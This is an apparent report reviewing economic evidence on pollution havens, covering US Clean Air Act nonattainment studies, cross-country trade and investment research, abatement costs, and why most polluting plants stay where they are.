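Some of these tests are not conclusive, because states that change their rules together may be racing or may be reacting to the same news. For example, a cheaper pollution filter would lead many states to tighten their rules at about the same time. Oates adds that even clear proof of competition would not show that the rules are too lax, since competition in the Oates and Schwab model produces the right ones.

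States have rarely set air quality standards stricter than the federal ones, as the Prisoner's Dilemma predicts. This is weak evidence for the model, though, because Congress told regulators to set the federal standards without regard to cost, so they may already be stricter than most states would want. Oates therefore prefers to look at pesticides and toxic chemicals, where federal law requires regulators to weigh costs against benefits. Many states have set stricter rules than the federal ones in those areas.

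## Natural experiments with US clean air rules

Theory does not determine how many firms move when rules differ. Some of the best evidence comes from within the United States, where neighboring counties have often faced very different rules under the same federal law.

### What nonattainment status requires

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on how much of each common pollutant the air may contain. An area that exceeds the limit for a pollutant is in "nonattainment" for it, and its state must write a plan to clean up the air. Factories in nonattainment areas face stricter rules than factories in attainment areas, and amendments in 1977 widened the difference.

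Since then, a company that wants to build a large polluting plant in a nonattainment county has had to get a permit, install the cleanest technology in existence regardless of cost, and offset the new emissions, often by paying an existing plant nearby to emit less. Becker and Henderson (1997), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, interviewed regulators and plant managers in Rhode Island and learned that negotiations over a major plant could involve almost weekly meetings for two years. An existing plant faces similar demands if it expands substantially. Otherwise, it usually has to add only the controls it can afford without undue strain.

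In an attainment county, regulators consider cost when they decide what a large new plant must install, and the owner does not need offsets. The technology rules mostly do not apply to small plants there.

The federal limit applies to the air rather than to individual smokestacks, so leniency towards one polluter can mean stricter rules for another. Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) makes this point about the Trump administration's exemptions for coal-fired power plants. If the exemptions make the air dirtier, states may have to tighten rules for other sources to meet the federal limit, and downwind states may demand cuts from upwind states.

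### Why this comes close to an experiment

Governments often set their rules in response to the industry they already have, which makes it hard to tell what the rules themselves do. Economists call this problem endogeneity. Ideally, an economist would assign strict rules to plants at random and observe the effects. Greenstone (2001) argues in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* that nonattainment status may be a reasonable substitute for random assignment. The federal limits are the same everywhere, so a county does not get strict rules because its own officials wanted them. Weather also affects which counties exceed the limits. In the 1970s, the air blowing into the New York region often exceeded the ozone limit before it arrived, partly because of emissions in the Ohio Valley.

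Nonattainment status is still not randomly assigned. Counties often have dirty air because they are good locations for factories. In the mid-1970s, the average county in nonattainment for carbon monoxide had 14 plants in the industries that emit most of it, while the average attainment county had one. Nonattainment counties were also richer and more urban.

Greenstone dealt with this by comparing how fast plants grew, using 1.75 million plant records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. He compared polluting plants in a nonattainment county with clean plants in the same county and with polluting plants elsewhere. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, the recession of the early 1980s hurt clean and polluting plants alike, so only the extra decline at the polluting ones can count as an effect of the rules. He also compared each plant's growth under strict rules with its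 growth under lax ones.

In a comparison of ozone-emitting plants alone, nonattainment status appeared to raise employment by 6.8 percent over five years. With the full set of controls, it lowered employment by 4.9 percent. The controls cannot remove the effect of a shock that hit polluting plants in nonattainment counties but neither their clean neighbors nor their competitors elsewhere.

### Fewer new plants and fewer jobs

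In *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000), Becker and Henderson estimated that nonattainment status cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent. Their 1997 working paper covered four industries that emit ingredients of ozone: organic chemicals, plastic products, metal containers and wood furniture. In the raw data, the share of new wood furniture plants that opened in counties that ended up in persistent nonattainment fell from 63 percent between 1967 and 1972 to 48 percent between 1987 and 1992. The plastic resin industry, which turned out not to be a major emitter, showed no effect. This makes it less likely that something other than regulation was driving plants out of these counties.

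The rules affected industries with large plants most, because regulators began with the biggest polluters. This helped small independent firms. The rules also helped old plants, which could keep running equipment that new competitors were not allowed to install. Becker and Henderson conclude that both advantages made the air dirtier than it would otherwise have been.

Greenstone's estimate covers more industries and four pollutants. Between 1972 and 1987, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to attainment counties, or 3.4 percent of all manufacturing employment. The plausible range runs from about 118,000 jobs to more than a million. Greenstone also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but the plausible ranges for both include zero. Plants that stayed open throughout also grew more slowly, so the losses did not come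 only from plants opening elsewhere.

These results are strong evidence of a pollution haven effect inside one country, but much weaker evidence of a national loss, because each compares one group of counties with another. Suppose that the strict counties and the lax counties would each have attracted 100 new plants in total, but 15 companies switch from a strict county to a lax one. The strict counties then get 85 plants and the lax ones 115. That is 26 percent fewer plants in the strict counties, although the national total is unchanged. If 29 companies switched, the gap would be 45 percent.

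Greenstone gave the same warning about jobs. If every lost job had moved to an attainment county, the estimate would be twice the true loss in nonattainment counties, and the national loss would be zero. He doubted that all the jobs had moved. Counties went in and out of nonattainment often, so a company could not count on escaping the rules by moving, and a steelworks or paper mill is expensive to abandon.

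### Most of the losses came after 1978

Greenstone had no official list of nonattainment counties for the early 1970s, so he obtained air monitor readings from the EPA through a freedom of information request and worked out which counties had exceeded the limits. But at the time, the EPA made its decisions by region rather than by county. *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agency divided the country into 247 regions whose counties shared the same air. If one county broke the limit, every county in its region within the same state went into nonattainment.

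In 1972, 2,069 counties, two-thirds of the total, were in nonattainment for particulates (dust, soot and smoke). In 1978 the EPA began judging counties individually, and the number dropped to 433. Many counties that Greenstone's method treated as lightly regulated before 1978 were therefore officially under the stricter rules.

Cropper and colleagues redid the analysis with the official designations. They found no detectable effect of 1972 status on employment in polluting industries, except for carbon monoxide in a comparison of neighboring counties. But in counties designated nonattainment for particulates in 1978, the share of jobs in polluting industries fell by about 1 percentage point relative to attainment counties, from a base of around 10 percent. That amounts to about 525,000 jobs on average over 1978 to 1988, with a plausible range of roughly 330,000 to 720,000.

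The total is close to Greenstone's, but the agreement is less reassuring because Greenstone attributes most of the loss to ozone and carbon monoxide rules, while Cropper and colleagues attribute it mainly to particulate rules.

Regulators seem to have concentrated on the dirtiest counties in each region and left the others largely alone, which may explain why the early designations did so little. Between 1972 and 1976, particulate levels fell faster in counties whose own monitors had exceeded the limit than in other counties. The change to county designations also coincided with the tougher rules of 1977, including offsets, and Cropper and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the two. Under either explanation, the early designations moved little industry because they put little pressure on most plants.

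### Where the work went

Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, followed individual plants and their owners from 1963 to 1987 to find out how much of the loss in strict counties was a gain elsewhere. They studied four industry groups with high particulate emissions: wood products; paper; stone, clay, glass and concrete; and iron and steel. They counted as regulated the 274 counties whose monitors exceeded the particulate limit in the early 1970s, where regulators had most reason to act.

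By 1987, employment at regulated plants was 26 percent lower than at comparable unregulated plants, and sales were 30 percent lower. The gap widened slowly, perhaps because rules on expansion matter more as a plant ages and its competitors build new plants.

Regulated plants owned by companies with several plants were 15 percentage points more likely than unregulated plants to have closed by 1987, but regulated plants that were a company's only site were no more likely to have closed. Companies with several plants, which made about 80 percent of the output in these industries, can fill an order from a different plant. Their unregulated plants grew more when a larger share of the company's workforce was in regulated counties.

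Curtis and colleagues then built a model of trade between 722 American regions to split the measured gap into decline in regulated areas and growth elsewhere. In the 2025 version, decline accounted for 55 percent of the gap and growth for 45 percent. Sales fell by 19.9 percent in regulated areas and rose by 17.6 percent in unregulated ones.

Regulated areas can lose a lot of sales relative to unregulated ones while the country as a whole loses little. If both kinds of area began with sales of $1,000, regulated areas would end with $801 and unregulated ones with $1,176. The gap between them would be $375, but total sales would fall by only $23, or about 1 percent. When the regions' real sizes are used in the model, polluting industries' total output falls by 1.3 percent.

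If the 55 percent share also applied to Greenstone's estimate, nonattainment counties would have lost about 325,000 jobs instead of 590,000, and many of those jobs would have reappeared in other counties. This is a rough estimate because the two studies cover different industries and pollutants.

In a revised version with the same title, Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2026) put the share from growth elsewhere at about 40 percent. They also estimate that the rules raised prices in the regulated industries by about 2 percent and saved about 10,500 lives a year, so the move did not cancel the health benefit.

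The split depends on the model. The 2025 version reproduces the growth of sister plants well but predicts much less growth in regions close to regulated ones than actually occurred, which suggests that more work moved than the model allows. Part of the 26 percent may also reflect a wider industrial decline. Employment in cleaner industries fell by about 10 percent in nonattainment counties as well. Curtis and colleagues think that regulators targeted those industries too, but nonattainment counties included many big industrial cities, and factories of all kinds were leaving such places. However, regulated and unregulated plants had followed similar paths before 1970, which is evidence against this explanation.

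### Pollution that changes its form

The job figures do not show whether pollution moved with the work. Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, used the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, a register of what plants release into air, water and land. Plants under particulate rules increased their releases into water by 105 percent, and their ratio of water to air emissions rose by 177 percent.

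One reason is that wet scrubbers, which clean exhaust by spraying it with water and chemicals, leave dirty liquid that must be disposed of. Gibson gives the example of a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over its air pollution and then dumped the waste in a river. Rules on water pollution often do not stop this. The register covers 689 chemicals, while the priority list under the Clean Water Act has 126.

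Companies also moved air pollution between their own sites. When an average plant came under regulation, air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants rose by 11 percent, according to Gibson's published estimate. Gibson's 2016 version put the rise at 13 percent and estimated that this leakage offset 57 percent of the cuts that regulated firms made. The resulting harm depends partly on where the unregulated plants are. Particulates mostly harm people nearby, so moving them from a city to a thinly populated county can still save lives. Air quality figures don't measure the separate harm from toxic waste in rivers.

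Vernon Henderson's 1996 paper *Effects of Air Quality Regulation* found that polluting industries were spreading from nonattainment to attainment areas. It also found that some local governments lowered their area's worst hourly ozone reading, on which its status depended, by spreading economic activity over the day without moving it elsewhere, but typical ozone levels did not improve.

### From the next county to another country

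Curtis and colleagues suggest that their estimates may give a credible upper bound on pollution haven effects between countries, because production probably moves more easily within a country than across a border. A company that shifts work from Ohio to Tennessee keeps its currency, its legal system and most of its customers, and it pays no tariff. In the earlier example of chemical plants, the number that left depended on how many were already close to leaving. An Ohio plant is more likely to be close to leaving for another American county than for Peru, because two American counties are often nearly equal alternatives.

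The argument works best when rules differ about as much between countries as between US counties. Plants in attainment counties still face some regulation, and Greenstone points out that the measured effects would probably be larger if the comparison were with places that had no rules, which may include some foreign countries. In the 1980s, the gap in sulfur controls between American copper smelters and the least regulated foreign ones was wider than most companies could find between two American counties. A larger saving might persuade a company to move a plant abroad, even though that is harder than moving it to another county.

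Firms also had less reason to go abroad because they could move within the country. A paper company, for example, could avoid the strictest rules by expanding in an attainment county. A nationwide tax on carbon dioxide would remove that option, and some companies that would have moved to another state might then consider moving abroad. Estimates from rules that covered only part of the United States cannot show how many would do so.

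The 1.3 percent fall in output does not measure moves abroad either, because the model of Curtis and colleagues has no foreign producers. Output falls in the model because the rules raise costs and prices at home. Comparisons between counties can also miss moves abroad. If federal rules that applied everywhere pushed some plants overseas from strict and lax counties alike, both groups would shrink together and the gap between them would not change.

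In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, the economist Rema Hanna (2010) used data on American multinationals' activity abroad and found that the Clean Air Act led regulated companies to produce more there. So moves within the country did not account for the whole effect. But production abroad is not necessarily production in a pollution haven. A chemical company that expands in Canada or West Germany escapes American rules but may not face weak ones. We need to know where companies expanded to tell whether they were seeking weak rules or only avoiding American ones.

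## Trade and investment data across countries

Trade records can show whether a country imports more goods from polluting industries after it tightens its environmental rules. In the 1980s and early 1990s, economists who compared these records with the costs of such rules mostly found little connection, and sometimes found the opposite of what they expected.

### The early puzzle

In *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) drew on more than a hundred studies. They concluded that the measured effects of regulation on exports, trade flows and plant location were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to test design.

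James Tobey's 1990 study of 23 countries is a typical example. Tobey tested whether countries with strict environmental policies exported less mining products, paper, chemicals, steel and metals than their resources would predict. Strictness made no detectable difference in any of the five industries.

Joseph Kalt compared changes in clean-up costs and net exports across 78 American industries between 1967 and 1977 and found no clear link. Among manufacturers alone, industries whose costs rose more did lose exports, and, surprisingly, the link grew stronger when Kalt left out chemicals. Chemical companies had some of the highest clean-up costs in the country, but they were also very successful exporters.

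Some polluting industry clearly shifted between 1965 and 1988. North America's share of world trade in pollution-intensive goods fell from 21 to 14 percent, while Southeast Asia's rose from 3.4 to 8.4 percent. But industrialized countries still exported most of these goods, and developing countries may have built steelworks simply because they needed more steel.

Data on foreign investment gave little more support to the pollution haven hypothesis. The chemical and mineral industries' share of American manufacturing investment abroad rose only from 25.7 to 26.5 percent between 1973 and 1985, and the share of the chemical industry's foreign investment that went to developing countries fell over the period. David Wheeler and Ashoka Mody found that multinationals chose countries mainly for their labor costs, markets and existing industry, and that corporate taxes hardly mattered. Because environmental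 costs resemble a tax, Jaffe and colleagues inferred that they probably mattered little too.

Some economists thought clean-up costs were too small to affect trade, and others thought strict rules had made firms more inventive. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) argued that these costs did affect trade and that flaws in the usual methods had hidden the effect.

### Canadian ore and Mexican labor

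Most early studies compared different industries at a single point in time. Levinson and Taylor show how this can mislead, using American trade with Canada and Mexico. The 20 American industries with the lowest abatement costs spent 0.12 percent of their value added (the value of their output minus the cost of materials) on pollution control, and the 20 with the highest costs spent 4.8 percent. Relative to industry size, net imports from Mexico were higher in the cleaner group, though the difference could be due to chance, while net imports from Canada were much higher in the dirtier group.

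Canada looks like the pollution haven in these figures, probably because it has the natural resources that dirty industries such as pulp mills need, while Mexico has plenty of labor for cleaner work such as assembly. Abatement costs are correlated with other traits that affect trade, so a simple comparison cannot separate their effects.

Comparing each industry with its own past removes most of this problem, because forests and labor supplies change slowly. Between 1977 and 1986, net imports from both countries rose most in the industries whose abatement costs rose most, although the difference for Mexico was again small enough to be due to chance.

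### Rules that respond to trade

Comparisons over time are still biased if a government changes its rules because of trade. For example, trade treaties limit tariffs, so a government may relax its pollution rules instead to help an industry struggling against imports. This is the same endogeneity problem that nonattainment status helped to solve within the United States.

Suppose imports of a product rise from 10 to 20 percent of sales because foreign producers have become more efficient. The government responds by cutting the industry's abatement costs from 3 to 2 percent of value added, which brings imports down to 18 percent. Each point of cost therefore raises imports by two points, but an economist who saw only that costs fell by one point while imports rose by eight might conclude that strict rules keep imports out.

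Ederington and Minier (2003), in *Is Environmental Policy a Secondary Trade Barrier?*, found signs that the United States uses environmental policy to protect industries from foreign competition. When they accounted for trade's influence on environmental rules, they estimated a significantly larger effect of the rules on trade than earlier studies had.

### When dirty plants drop out of the average

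Stricter rules can lower an industry's average abatement cost by causing its dirtier plants to close. Suppose plants that account for half of an industry's sales spend 4 percent of their revenue on abatement and the rest spend nothing, so the average is 2 percent. The government then tightens the rules, and the dirty plants must spend 6 percent. Many can't compete and close, until dirty plants account for only a tenth of the industry's sales. The average falls to 0.6 percent.

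The clean plants still sell $50 million, and the surviving dirty ones sell about $5.6 million. If customers buy as much as before, imports rise by about $44 million. Dirty plants now make up about a tenth of the industry's sales, so its average abatement cost is a tenth of 6 percent, or 0.6 percent. If the mix of plants had stayed the same, the average would have risen to 3 percent. An economist who has only the averages sees costs fall by more than two-thirds while imports increase sharply, and wrongly concludes that abatement costs did not cause the rise in imports.

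Foreign rules can cause a similar error. If Mexico tightens its rules, some dirty production may return to the United States. Imports then fall and average American abatement costs rise, although American rules have not changed.

To check how much this might matter, Levinson and Taylor recalculated American abatement costs as if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1974. The recalculated costs were higher than the actual ones, and the gap widened with finer industry categories. So American industry had shifted towards cleaner goods, though the calculation does not show how much of the shift was due to regulation. They also note that the error can go in the opposite direction, since some very dirty industries need to stay near their raw materials, while fairly clean assembly work moves easily.

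Using narrower categories reduces the problem, but no practical definition of an industry removes it. It may be worse in international data. Levinson and Taylor had data on about 130 manufacturing industries, while the global database that Copeland and colleagues used for their review divides the whole economy into 35.

### Measuring how strict the rules are

The American abatement survey asked managers how much less they would have spent without environmental rules. Jaffe and colleagues note that this is hard to answer, because a company might control some pollution anyway to avoid lawsuits or to stay on good terms with its neighbors. The survey records no cost when a plant closes because of a new rule. According to the survey, investment in abatement equipment fell from about 0.8 percent of value added in 1975 to 0.2 percent in 1984, which is hard to believe because regulation was growing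 at the time. One reason may be that the exemptions for old plants led owners to put off new investment. Levinson and Taylor therefore used only the cost of operating abatement equipment.

Few other countries collected comparable figures, so international studies need other measures. Tobey used a ranking of countries by their environmental policies, but a country can have strict laws and not enforce them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes an index that scores policies such as pollution taxes and emission limits from 0 to 6. The index allows comparisons over many years, but it mainly covers climate and air pollution. It also gives each country one overall score, although the same law may cost a smelter far more than a bakery.

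Other economists use energy prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax. Prices are easy to observe, and companies can't ignore them as they might an unenforced law. But prices also change with the world oil market, and economists can learn little from them about rules on lead or sulfur.

Using pollution to measure how strict a country's environmental rules are creates another problem. Charles Kolstad and Yuqing Xing treated high sulfur dioxide emissions per dollar of national income as a sign of lax rules, and found that American chemical companies invested more in countries with high emissions. Jaffe and colleagues thought it equally likely that the investment had caused the pollution, or that something else had caused both.

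### What better methods found

Levinson and Taylor needed changes in abatement costs that were unrelated to an industry's own trade. They used the fact that American states set much environmental policy and that industries cluster in different states. Suppose a state has many refineries and a few small foundries. If the refineries expand, the state may tighten its air rules for everyone, which raises the foundries' costs for a reason unrelated to trade in castings.

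For each industry, they took the states where it operated in 1977 and calculated how much of each of 14 pollutants other industries emitted there in each later year, and how residents' incomes changed. They used these figures as instruments, meaning outside influences that help predict the industry's abatement costs, and then estimated how the predicted costs affected trade.

Without instrumental variables, a rise in abatement costs of one percentage point of value added raised net imports from Mexico by 0.064 percent of American shipments, and from Canada by 0.53 percent. Using instrumental variables increased these estimates to 0.144 and 0.79 percent. A 1 percent increase in abatement costs raised net imports by about 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada.

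The average industry shipped $15.6 billion of goods a year, and its abatement costs rose by 0.64 percentage points over the decade. The predicted increase in net imports from Mexico is therefore 0.0064 × 0.144 × $15.6 billion, or about $14 million a year. The table compares such predictions with the growth in imports plus exports, in 1982 dollars.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Average industry: net imports due to higher abatement costs | $14 million | $79 million |
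| Average industry: growth in total trade | $154 million | $601 million |
| 20 industries with the largest cost increases: net imports due to those costs | $82 million | $453 million |
| The same 20 industries: growth in total trade | $143 million | $595 million |

For the average industry, the effect equals about 10 percent of the growth in trade. The figures for the 20 hardest-hit industries are much larger, but Levinson and Taylor warn that they apply an average relationship to extreme cases. The effects are small compared with production. The predicted increases from both countries total about 0.6 percent of shipments for the average industry and about 2.5 percent for the 20 hardest-hit.

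The instruments have weaknesses. Industries in states where other pollution grew mostly had slower growth in abatement costs, the opposite of the refinery example. The instruments also failed a standard test of whether they are unrelated to other influences on trade. But Levinson and Taylor tried seven variations, including dropping industries that dominated a state's economy and accounting for oil prices, and the effect always remained positive and larger than the estimate without instruments.

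Other studies using different methods found effects in the same direction. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four papers on American trade, including those by Levinson and Taylor and by Ederington and Minier, all of which found that stricter environmental policy raised net imports. But these papers do not trace production to its new location, so they can't show what happened to pollution there.

Canada's environmental standards were similar to American ones, so the extra imports from Canada suggest that American plants lost business to the nearest capable competitors. That is still a pollution haven effect, even though Canada was not a pollution haven.

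### Where multinationals pollute

*Exporting Pollution*, by Ben-David and colleagues, uses data on individual multinationals' carbon dioxide emissions in each country where they operate. Companies based in countries with strict environmental policies did more of their polluting abroad, in countries with weaker policies. Unlike Hanna's study of American multinationals, the paper identifies the kind of country that received the pollution.

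Stricter policy at home was the main reason companies moved production abroad, and lenient policy abroad did much less to attract them. If this is right, a government that weakens its rules to win multinational investment may gain little. Countries may receive dirty production because their rules were already weaker when another country tightened its own.

Although companies from strict countries polluted more abroad, they also emitted somewhat less carbon dioxide worldwide than other companies, as their lower emissions at home more than offset the increase. This comparison doesn't show how much leakage the rules caused, because a company's total leaves out any rise in emissions at foreign competitors that win its customers.

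### Trade between rich and poor countries

Even a clear pollution haven effect would not show that freer trade sends dirty industry to poor countries. The OECD paper *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?* examined trade among OECD members and large emerging economies such as China and India in the 1990s and 2000s. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from their size and distance, and tested whether environmental policy explained the remaining differences in trade. Stricter policy had no significant effect on a country's total trade in manufactured goods, but it was linked to weaker exports in dirty industries and stronger exports in clean ones.

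The effect was stronger for the part of exports that a country makes itself. If a country exports a $20,000 car containing $8,000 of imported parts, its own rules directly affect only the remaining $12,000, so the effect looks smaller in figures for total exports. Even so, environmental policy affected exports notably less than lower trade barriers did.

South Asia is a useful test because its environmental rules are much weaker than those of its rich customers. Saleem and Gozgor (2025), in *Pollution havens or competitive advantage?*, found that South Asian countries had become strong exporters in several polluting industries, as the pollution haven hypothesis predicts. But their statistical tests did not support weak regulation as the explanation, and they rejected the hypothesis for trade between South Asia and the OECD. In a February 2026 article for ProMarket, they were more cautious,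 attributing the growth of these exports at least as much to other forces, such as rising demand and industrial upgrading, as to companies fleeing regulation, so a modest pollution haven effect remains possible.

*COVID-19 Pandemic, Environmental Regulations and Trade* (2022) concludes that Central Asia and neighboring countries have become a pollution haven for the OECD. *The Environmental Smile Curve* (Dosi, Riccio and Virgillito, 2025) finds that developing countries specialize in stages of production with high emissions and low earnings, while rich countries keep cleaner and better-paid work such as design. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts this pattern, but poor countries might do the factory work because of their low wages rather than their environmental rules.

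Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. *Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, a meta-analysis (statistical summary) of 43 earlier studies, found that studies using finer industry categories were more likely to support the hypothesis, as expected given the problem with averages, and that allowing for endogeneity made estimates more reliable. *Trade Openness and Environmental Emissions*, a meta-analysis of 88 studies on the broader effect of trade on pollution, found that trade raises emissions, though the result was robust only for carbon dioxide and not for sulfur dioxide. The increase was greater in developed countries than in developing ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trade lets rich countries send their pollution to poor ones.

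### Why the effect does not produce the predicted trade

Duan, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the "Pollution Haven"*, used a model of world trade to investigate why so many economists find a pollution haven effect but not the pattern of trade that should follow from it. In the model, they set each industry's pollution tax at its world average in every country. Dirty industries grew in countries that had been strict and shrank in those that had been lax, so the model contains a pollution haven effect.

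Duan and colleagues then restored the original taxes and cut trade costs by 20 percent. World emissions rose, but where dirty industries moved had almost nothing to do with how strict each country's rules were. When they removed every difference between countries from the model except the strictness of the rules, freer trade did send dirty industries to countries with lax rules. As they put the other differences back one at a time, differences in productivity did the most to offset this pattern, followed by trade costs. Earlier work had mostly attributed the offset to the abundance of capital in rich countries.

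The model infers each country's pollution tax from how much its industries emit per dollar of output, rather than measuring environmental rules directly. A country whose factories are clean because they are new, or because they burn gas instead of coal, therefore appears to have strict rules. The conclusion that rules matter less than productivity depends partly on how well emissions indicate strictness, a difficulty Jaffe and colleagues also saw in Kolstad and Xing's study.

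## What strict rules cost firms, and why most stay

Duan and colleagues found that differences in productivity and trade costs mostly offset the attraction of weak rules. The accounts of individual plants help explain why. Most factories spend little on pollution control, and many of those that spend a lot would lose more by moving than they would save.

### What pollution control costs

The U.S. Census Bureau surveyed about 20,000 manufacturing plants on what they spent in 2005 to control air pollution, treat water and deal with solid waste. Running these controls, including depreciation on the equipment, cost $20.7 billion, or 0.44 percent of the value of American manufacturers' shipments. The table compares some industries.

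| Industry | Running costs, % of sales | Pollution control, % of new investment |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Primary metals | 1.1 | 11.4 |
| Paper | 1.1 | 10.2 |
| Chemicals | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Petroleum and coal products | 0.8 | 15.8 |
| Machinery | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Some narrower industries spend more on pollution control. According to the World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*, the ten industries with the highest costs spent about 3 percent of sales on it, compared with 16 percent on labor and 9 percent on energy. The average manufacturer spent 54 percent of sales on materials, 16 percent on labor and 2 percent on energy.

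At those shares, the average plant would save about as much by moving somewhere with equally productive workers and 3 percent lower wages as by avoiding all environmental rules. In the ten industries with the highest compliance costs, wages would have to be about a fifth lower, or energy a third cheaper, for a move to save as much. Gaps that large are common between rich and poor countries, although workers in the poorer country may also produce less per hour.

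Tariffs were also a bigger cost than pollution control. Between 1978 and 1992, the average American industry spent about 1 percent of its materials bill on pollution control, or very roughly 0.6 percent of sales. Importers of competing goods paid duties averaging 4.6 percent of the goods' value, according to the data used in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005). Copeland and colleagues note that dirty goods tend to face lower tariffs and other trade barriers, so tariffs protect dirty industries less than others.

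Companies, governments and others in the European Union invested €79 billion in environmental protection in 2025, or 1.9 percent of all investment there. About two-thirds of it went to wastewater and waste management and only 11 percent to air and climate, according to Cyprus Mail's *Wastewater treatment leads EU environmental spending* (2026).

The American figures probably understate the burden, since plants that have closed report no costs. The figures are also old, as EPA's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures* lists no survey after 2005 and attributes this to a lack of funding. Adjusted for inflation, running costs fell from $24.7 billion in 1994 to $20.7 billion in 2005, but the figures do not show how much of the fall came from cheaper equipment and how much from dirty plants closing.

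Pollution control spending that is small relative to sales can also be large relative to profit. A steelworks that makes $5 in profit on every $100 of sales, after spending $1.10 on pollution control, would earn 22 percent more without that expense. That is a strong reason to look abroad, but only if its other costs would stay the same.

### What keeps a plant where it is

Suppose a paper mill cost $1 billion to build, sells $500 million of paper a year and spends 1.1 percent of that, or $5.5 million, on pollution control. A replacement abroad would also cost $1 billion, and interest on that at 5 percent would be $50 million a year, so the owner would not move even to a country with no pollution rules.

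Once the old mill wears out, however, the owner has to spend the $1 billion wherever the new mill goes, so the full $5.5 million counts in deciding where to build. This may be one reason nonattainment rules sharply reduced the number of new plants, while the gap between existing plants in strict and lax counties took years to appear.

Shipping costs keep plants that make heavy goods near their customers. Cement costs so much to ship relative to its price that even a large rise in pollution control costs would not make firms move their plants far away. Bricks and concrete are similar. Jewelry, computers and aircraft parts cost little to ship for their value, so their makers can choose among many more places.

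Firms may also stay to be near others in their industry. Carpet mills, for example, cluster together, and each gains from nearby suppliers, trained workers and ideas that spread between firms. The whole industry might do better in a cheaper region, but no single mill would want to move first and lose those benefits.

Skills matter most when the alternative is a poor country. Ederington and colleagues found that American industries which came to rely more on skilled labor and capital did better in trade with poorer countries, but not with rich ones. An owner who moves also has to trust the new country's government and courts for the life of the plant, which may be decades for a refinery. If the owner expects that country to tighten its rules within ten years, the savings may end before they cover the cost of moving.

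### Why the dirtiest industries respond least

Ederington and colleagues tested whether these ties hide the effect of environmental rules on trade. They followed 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992 and compared changes in each industry's pollution control costs (as a share of its materials costs) with changes in its net imports (as a share of its shipments). Across all industries and trading partners, they found no statistically significant effect. They then scored each industry on its shipping costs, the value of its buildings relative to its sales, and how tightly its plants cluster.

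An extra percentage point of cost raised net imports by about 1 percent of shipments for an industry in the middle on all three measures, by 1.5 percent for one near the mobile end of each scale, and by only 0.2 percent for one near the immobile end. The value of buildings explained most of the difference. Clustering explained little, but it is a poor measure of how hard a plant is to move, since an industry may also cluster around a local resource.

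Ederington and colleagues found that dirty industries were less sensitive to pollution-control costs than clean ones. They estimated that a rise in these costs of one percentage point of the materials bill raised net imports by about 0.8 percent of shipments in an industry where the costs averaged 1 percent of that bill, but by only 0.2 percent where the costs averaged 3 percent. The statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak, and the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily industries could move. Dirty industries, such as pulp mills and cement works, are probably less sensitive because they are hard to move.

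This changes how to read the old finding that rules hardly matter. Suppose an economist studies eight heavy industries and two mobile ones. New rules raise costs by 2 points in each heavy industry, and each point adds 0.2 percent of shipments to net imports, so net imports rise by 0.4 percent of shipments. In each mobile industry, costs rise by only half a point, but each point adds 1.5 percent, so net imports rise by 0.75 percent. The economist sees that net imports rose less in the industries whose costs rose four times as much, and may conclude that rules do not harm trade, or even help it.

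The effect of each extra point of cost was not easiest to see in the industries that spend the most on pollution control, which suggests that the old results were not weak only because these costs are too low to matter. Low costs still limit the total damage, because a small effect multiplied by a small cost increase is very small.

Averaging across countries also hides effects. An extra point of cost did not raise net imports from the OECD's mostly rich members, but it raised net imports from other countries by 0.25 percent of shipments. Ederington and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped countries by the strictness of their environmental policies, but the effect for lax countries could have been due to chance. The result for rich countries seems to conflict with Levinson and Taylor's finding that stricter rules increased imports from Canada, though Canada is next door and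 the OECD average includes distant countries such as Japan.

Dirty industries' products often cross borders, but the industries can still be harder to move than, say, bicycle makers. Copeland and colleagues' trade figure of 22 percent for the dirtiest industries comes from a comparison with services such as real estate, which can hardly be traded. It also averages very different businesses, from shipping at 41 percent to cement, glass and similar materials at 11 percent and electricity, gas and water at 2 percent.

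### What executives say about choosing a site

Surveys of executives are consistent with the cost figures. Graham (1998), in *Environmental Protection & the States*, reports that labor, real estate, transport, energy and taxes usually matter far more than environmental costs in decisions to relocate. Graham adds that some companies with plants in many places find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere, so they have little to gain from a state with lax rules.

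These surveys are weak evidence about the industries that matter most here. An executive at a furniture company and one at a refinery may both rank wages first, but the refinery executive's answer is more relevant to pollution havens. Rankings are also a poor guide to close decisions, because a factor that executives rank sixth may settle the choice between two sites with similar wages, roads and taxes. And few executives would want to tell an interviewer that they picked a site because it let them pollute.

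According to Graham, one important exception is that new rules with short deadlines can close individual factories, because old plants are expensive to refit and small or struggling companies may not survive the cost.

### Porter's claim that strict rules can pay

So far, this report has treated strict rules as a cost to firms. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, challenged this view in 1991 and made the case at length with Claas van der Linde in 1995. According to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), their argument starts from the idea that pollution is often a sign of wasted resources. When solvent evaporates from a paint shop, for example, the company loses something it paid for.

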